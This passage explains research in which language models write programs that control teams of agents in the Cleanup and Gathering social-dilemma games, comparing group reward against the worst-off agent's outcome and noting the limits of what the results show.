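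The best programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned the group an average of 2.75 points per step. A Q-learner that stored its estimates in a table earned −0.16, which Gallego attributes to the difficulty of assigning credit between cleaning and harvesting. The comparison can't establish that cause, because the Q-learner trained for only 1,000 episodes and saw a simplified summary of the map, and either limitation could explain the result as well as poor credit assignment could. Purely selfish rewards can't explain it, because the Q-learner received half of its reward from the group average, plus a bonus for cleaning.

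The language model that writes the program also faces a credit-assignment problem. A low score can mean that too few agents cleaned and apples didn't grow, or that too many cleaned and nobody had time to eat. If the model sees only the average reward, it can't tell which problem to correct. When Gallego also told the model how evenly agents shared the reward and how late in the episode they earned it, Gemini's programs improved from 1.79 to 2.75 points per step. They began to adjust the number of cleaners to the amount of waste instead of assigning fixed cleaners.

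*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, May 2026) added a second language model that rewrote the first one's instructions, feedback and helper functions to maximize either the group reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. The table shows averages over two runs in Cleanup.

| Model writing the program | Goal | Group reward per step | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group reward | 3.20 | −211 |
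| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Group reward | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

The programs written for group reward made some agents permanent cleaners. Each shot of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point in this version, so these agents finished with large losses. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the second model told the first to divide the cleaning among the agents. In three of four runs, a few agents cleaned for a while before others took over. In the fourth, all the agents switched between cleaning and eating at the same time, depending on how dirty the river was. With Gemini's programs, this far fairer result reduced the group's reward by only about 1 per cent.

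One program controls all ten agents in each team, so no agent can decide on its own to free-ride. As Gallego acknowledges, this replaces the dilemma with a scheduling problem. The high scores show that good cooperative policies for Cleanup exist and that a language model can write them without millions of practice steps. They don't show that self-interested agents would follow these policies, since a permanent cleaner that loses 200 points could avoid the loss by doing nothing.

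The other game in the study, Gathering, is not a substitute for Harvest. Its apples grow back after a fixed time no matter how many the agents eat, so a program never has to leave an apple uneaten now to keep apples growing later.
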